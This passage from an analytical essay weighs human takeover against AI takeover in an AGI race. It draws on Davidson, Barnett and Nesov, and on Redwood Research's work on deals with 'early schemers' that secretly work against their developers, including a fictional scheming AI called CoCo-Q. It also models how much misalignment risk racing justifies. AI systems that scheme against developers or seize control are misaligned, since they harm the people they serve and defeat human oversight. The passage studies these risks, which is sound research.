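Davidson argues that evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness, while developers reward AI systems for being kind, patient and honest. A person who seizes control of the world is also likely to be worse than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic, traits that developers would try not to encourage in AI. A superintelligent AI would probably also be better than a human ruler at avoiding disastrous mistakes, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid the same ones.

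But Davidson also gives reasons to think an AI that takes over could have bad values. A takeover would mean its training had failed, so its values may be far worse than those of the AIs people use today. He thinks, though, that a takeover would mostly show that developers failed to make the AI accept human control, and would be only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values. Future developers may also train AI mostly on automated tasks that reward success, with much less training in kindness. This could produce an AI that cares about finishing projects efficiently and does something almost worthless with the universe.

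A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk had often discussed the question, and that the commenter and various others had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. Davidson gives no numbers, and evidence from helpful chatbots may not apply to an AI capable of taking over. His argument is strongest as a warning about one-person rule, which could come from either side in a race. If victory for a citizen's own country carried the same risk of dictatorship as a rival's victory, r could still be close to 1.

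Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, objects to favouring human values because he considers the preference largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He would include unaligned AIs in the legal system and give them some control over the future, just as he would with human children who don't share all his values. This suggests that m could be close to r, but sharing control under a common legal system differs greatly from losing all control to an AI. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay compares living alongside such AIs to population growth, which also adds people with different values and reduces each person's relative power. The commenter argues that someone alive today is still probably better off among 8 billion people than among 800 million, but accepts that the comparison might not hold if the AIs united against humans.

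### Whether trade would also work with misaligned AI

A serious objection to the case against racing is that if trade can recover most of what a party would lose to a human rival, perhaps it can also recover most of what the party would lose to a misaligned AI. Suppose trade recovers half of the loss in both cases. The forum commenter's figures then rise from 0.67 to 0.83 for r and from 0.11 to 0.56 for m, but the acceptable risk in a level race stays at about 0.42 points, because the gain from winning and the loss from misalignment have both halved. The same would happen with any other shared fraction.

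Trade therefore weakens the case for racing only if it recovers a larger share of the loss to a human rival than of the loss to misaligned AI. If it recovers half of the loss to a human rival and none of the loss to AI, the acceptable risk falls to 0.19 points. If it recovers 80 per cent of the loss to a human rival and 40 per cent of the loss to AI, the acceptable risk falls to 0.12 points.

One reason to expect trade with AI to fail is that a superintelligence might not need anything from humans. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky expects misaligned AIs to be so powerful that people would have almost nothing to offer them and no way to defend themselves. AIs might make deals with one another, but humans would be too weak to take part. The same argument applies to a human victor with a decisive strategic advantage, who wouldn't need anything from the losers either.

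The difference between the two victors would then depend on goodwill. Most people have some sympathy for strangers, while nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have any. This supports a higher r for people with satiable preferences, but only weakly for people with linear ones.

A misaligned AI might also kill everyone, which would leave nobody to bargain with later. A victorious human government would probably leave many people alive, including some who shared the losers' aims. If those people owned resources, they could buy distant galaxies or help fund a shared good. But if a dictator owned everything, the survivors would have nothing to trade.

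An AI might instead leave people alive with a small share. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that this is likely if AI development continues on its present course. A superintelligence would need very few of its resources to preserve humanity. It would also have no use for human labour, so it would lack that motive for treating people as humans treat farm animals. Slight goodwill, perhaps from training on human writing, would be enough for it to keep people alive. Nesov compares this to how people might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could protect safely and with few resources.

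Readers disagreed about whether an AI would spare humanity just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. One pointed out that an AI building structures around the Sun could leave enough light for Earth by giving up the equivalent of a few dollars to a billionaire, but billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone. Another replied that humans spend some of their resources on endangered species, and that a similar effort by AI would be enough to preserve humanity. Even if humanity were preserved, the people alive today might not survive. Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy AI could let them die, keep genetic and cultural records, and recreate humanity when it was more convenient.

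Nesov estimates that humanity could colonise about 4 billion galaxies. One galaxy might satisfy someone with modest wants, but to someone with linear preferences it would be worth only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. In a level race, a person with modest wants and an r of 0.95 should accept about 0.05 percentage points of extra risk per point of winning probability if misaligned AI would leave them nothing. An even chance that it would leave them a fully satisfying share would raise this only to about 0.09. A 90 per cent chance would raise it to 0.6, but Nesov's argument doesn't justify that much confidence.

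### Deals before an AI can take over

Trade with a misaligned AI is more promising while humans are still stronger. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of taking over. In its fictional scenario, set in March 2028, an AI called CoCo-Q would love to control the future but knows that it isn't capable enough. Its developers, who can't tell whether it is misaligned, might offer to pay it to reveal any misalignment and cooperate. According to the paper, an AI that could take over probably wouldn't want this kind of deal, but a weaker one might have no better option.

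The timing matters because a deal becomes harder to reach as the AI's chance of taking over rises. Suppose an AI values resources linearly and gets nothing if it rebels and fails. If it has a 1 per cent chance of taking over and an even chance that humans will keep their promise, it should accept any offer above 2 per cent of all resources to give up that chance. If its chance of taking over rises to 60 per cent, even a promise of all resources would be too little, because it would expect to receive only half of them.

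If humanity's preferences are also linear, the early deal by itself produces no gain. The developers give up 1 per cent of the resources on average to remove a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. They gain only if the AI also does something useful, such as exposing a flaw in its training before they build a more dangerous successor.

In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research examines what could prevent deals with such AIs. A deal fails if the AI has nothing useful to offer or no reason to believe the humans' promises. Pan argues that these obstacles are rarely absolute and that a generous offer can partly make up for low credibility. She told Transformer, in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that AIs wouldn't need inner experiences to make deals, as long as they responded to incentives.

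Some AIs may be satisfied with much less than CoCo-Q would need. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers AIs that mainly want a high reward or score and care little about influencing the world. Developers could give such an AI what it wants as long as it wasn't caught behaving dangerously, provided this didn't make it less useful or more ambitious. Both sides could then gain a great deal, as two people can when one has modest wants and the other wants as many galaxies as possible.

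These early deals would mainly reduce q, the probability that misaligned AI takes control. They would raise m only if an AI kept its promise to share after it had won, which is as doubtful as a human doing so. Bargaining with either humans or AI therefore works best before anyone has decisive power. A race leaves less time for bargaining, so the possibility of deals with AI is not necessarily a reason to worry less about racing.

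### What the published figures imply for racing

The next table applies the formula to the published figures. It shows how many percentage points of extra misalignment risk a party in a level race should accept to raise its chance of winning by one point. One column keeps the 10 per cent chance of misalignment from the earlier examples, and the other uses 35 per cent, Greenblatt's estimate of the probability that misaligned AI takes over. The values of r and m for Yudkowsky and Soares and for Davidson are illustrative, because none of them gives such figures.

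| Whose view, and what it assumes | r | m | If q is 10% | If q is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum commenter, for someone who would rule personally | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Forum commenter, for a citizen who values both governments equally | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Greenblatt, for someone who would rule personally | 0.15 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| Greenblatt, for a citizen when both rivals are democracies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
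| Greenblatt, for a citizen who thinks the rival's victory would be worthless | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Barnett, if m equals r and both are below 1 | Equal to m | Equal to r | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, if the rival is a dictator and the party's own side is not | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The answers range from zero to more than three points, and Greenblatt's 15 per cent alone is consistent with anything from 0 to 1.8. The choice of comparison matters more than the exact estimate. A would-be ruler compares the rival with themselves, while a citizen compares the rival with their own government. Advocates of racing usually speak for citizens, so a low estimate of what humanity will achieve does not by itself support their case. They need to show that the rival would do much worse than their own government.

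Citizens could reasonably disagree about how much would be lost if the Chinese government won the race to AGI, depending on what they value. Someone who mainly wants people to be comfortable might think a wealthy and secure government would provide most of that, and might even relax its repression once nobody could overthrow it. Someone who hopes for centuries of free debate and moral progress might think permanent rule by a few leaders would lose most of the future's value.

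Uncertainty about m matters much more when r is low. If q is 10 per cent, raising m from 0 to 0.3 increases the acceptable risk from 0.09 to 0.14 points when r is 0.9, and from 1.8 to 4.5 points when r is 0. If m reached 0.5, a party that expected nothing from its rival would have no reason to fear misalignment, because it would value a future under misaligned AI as much as an even chance of winning.
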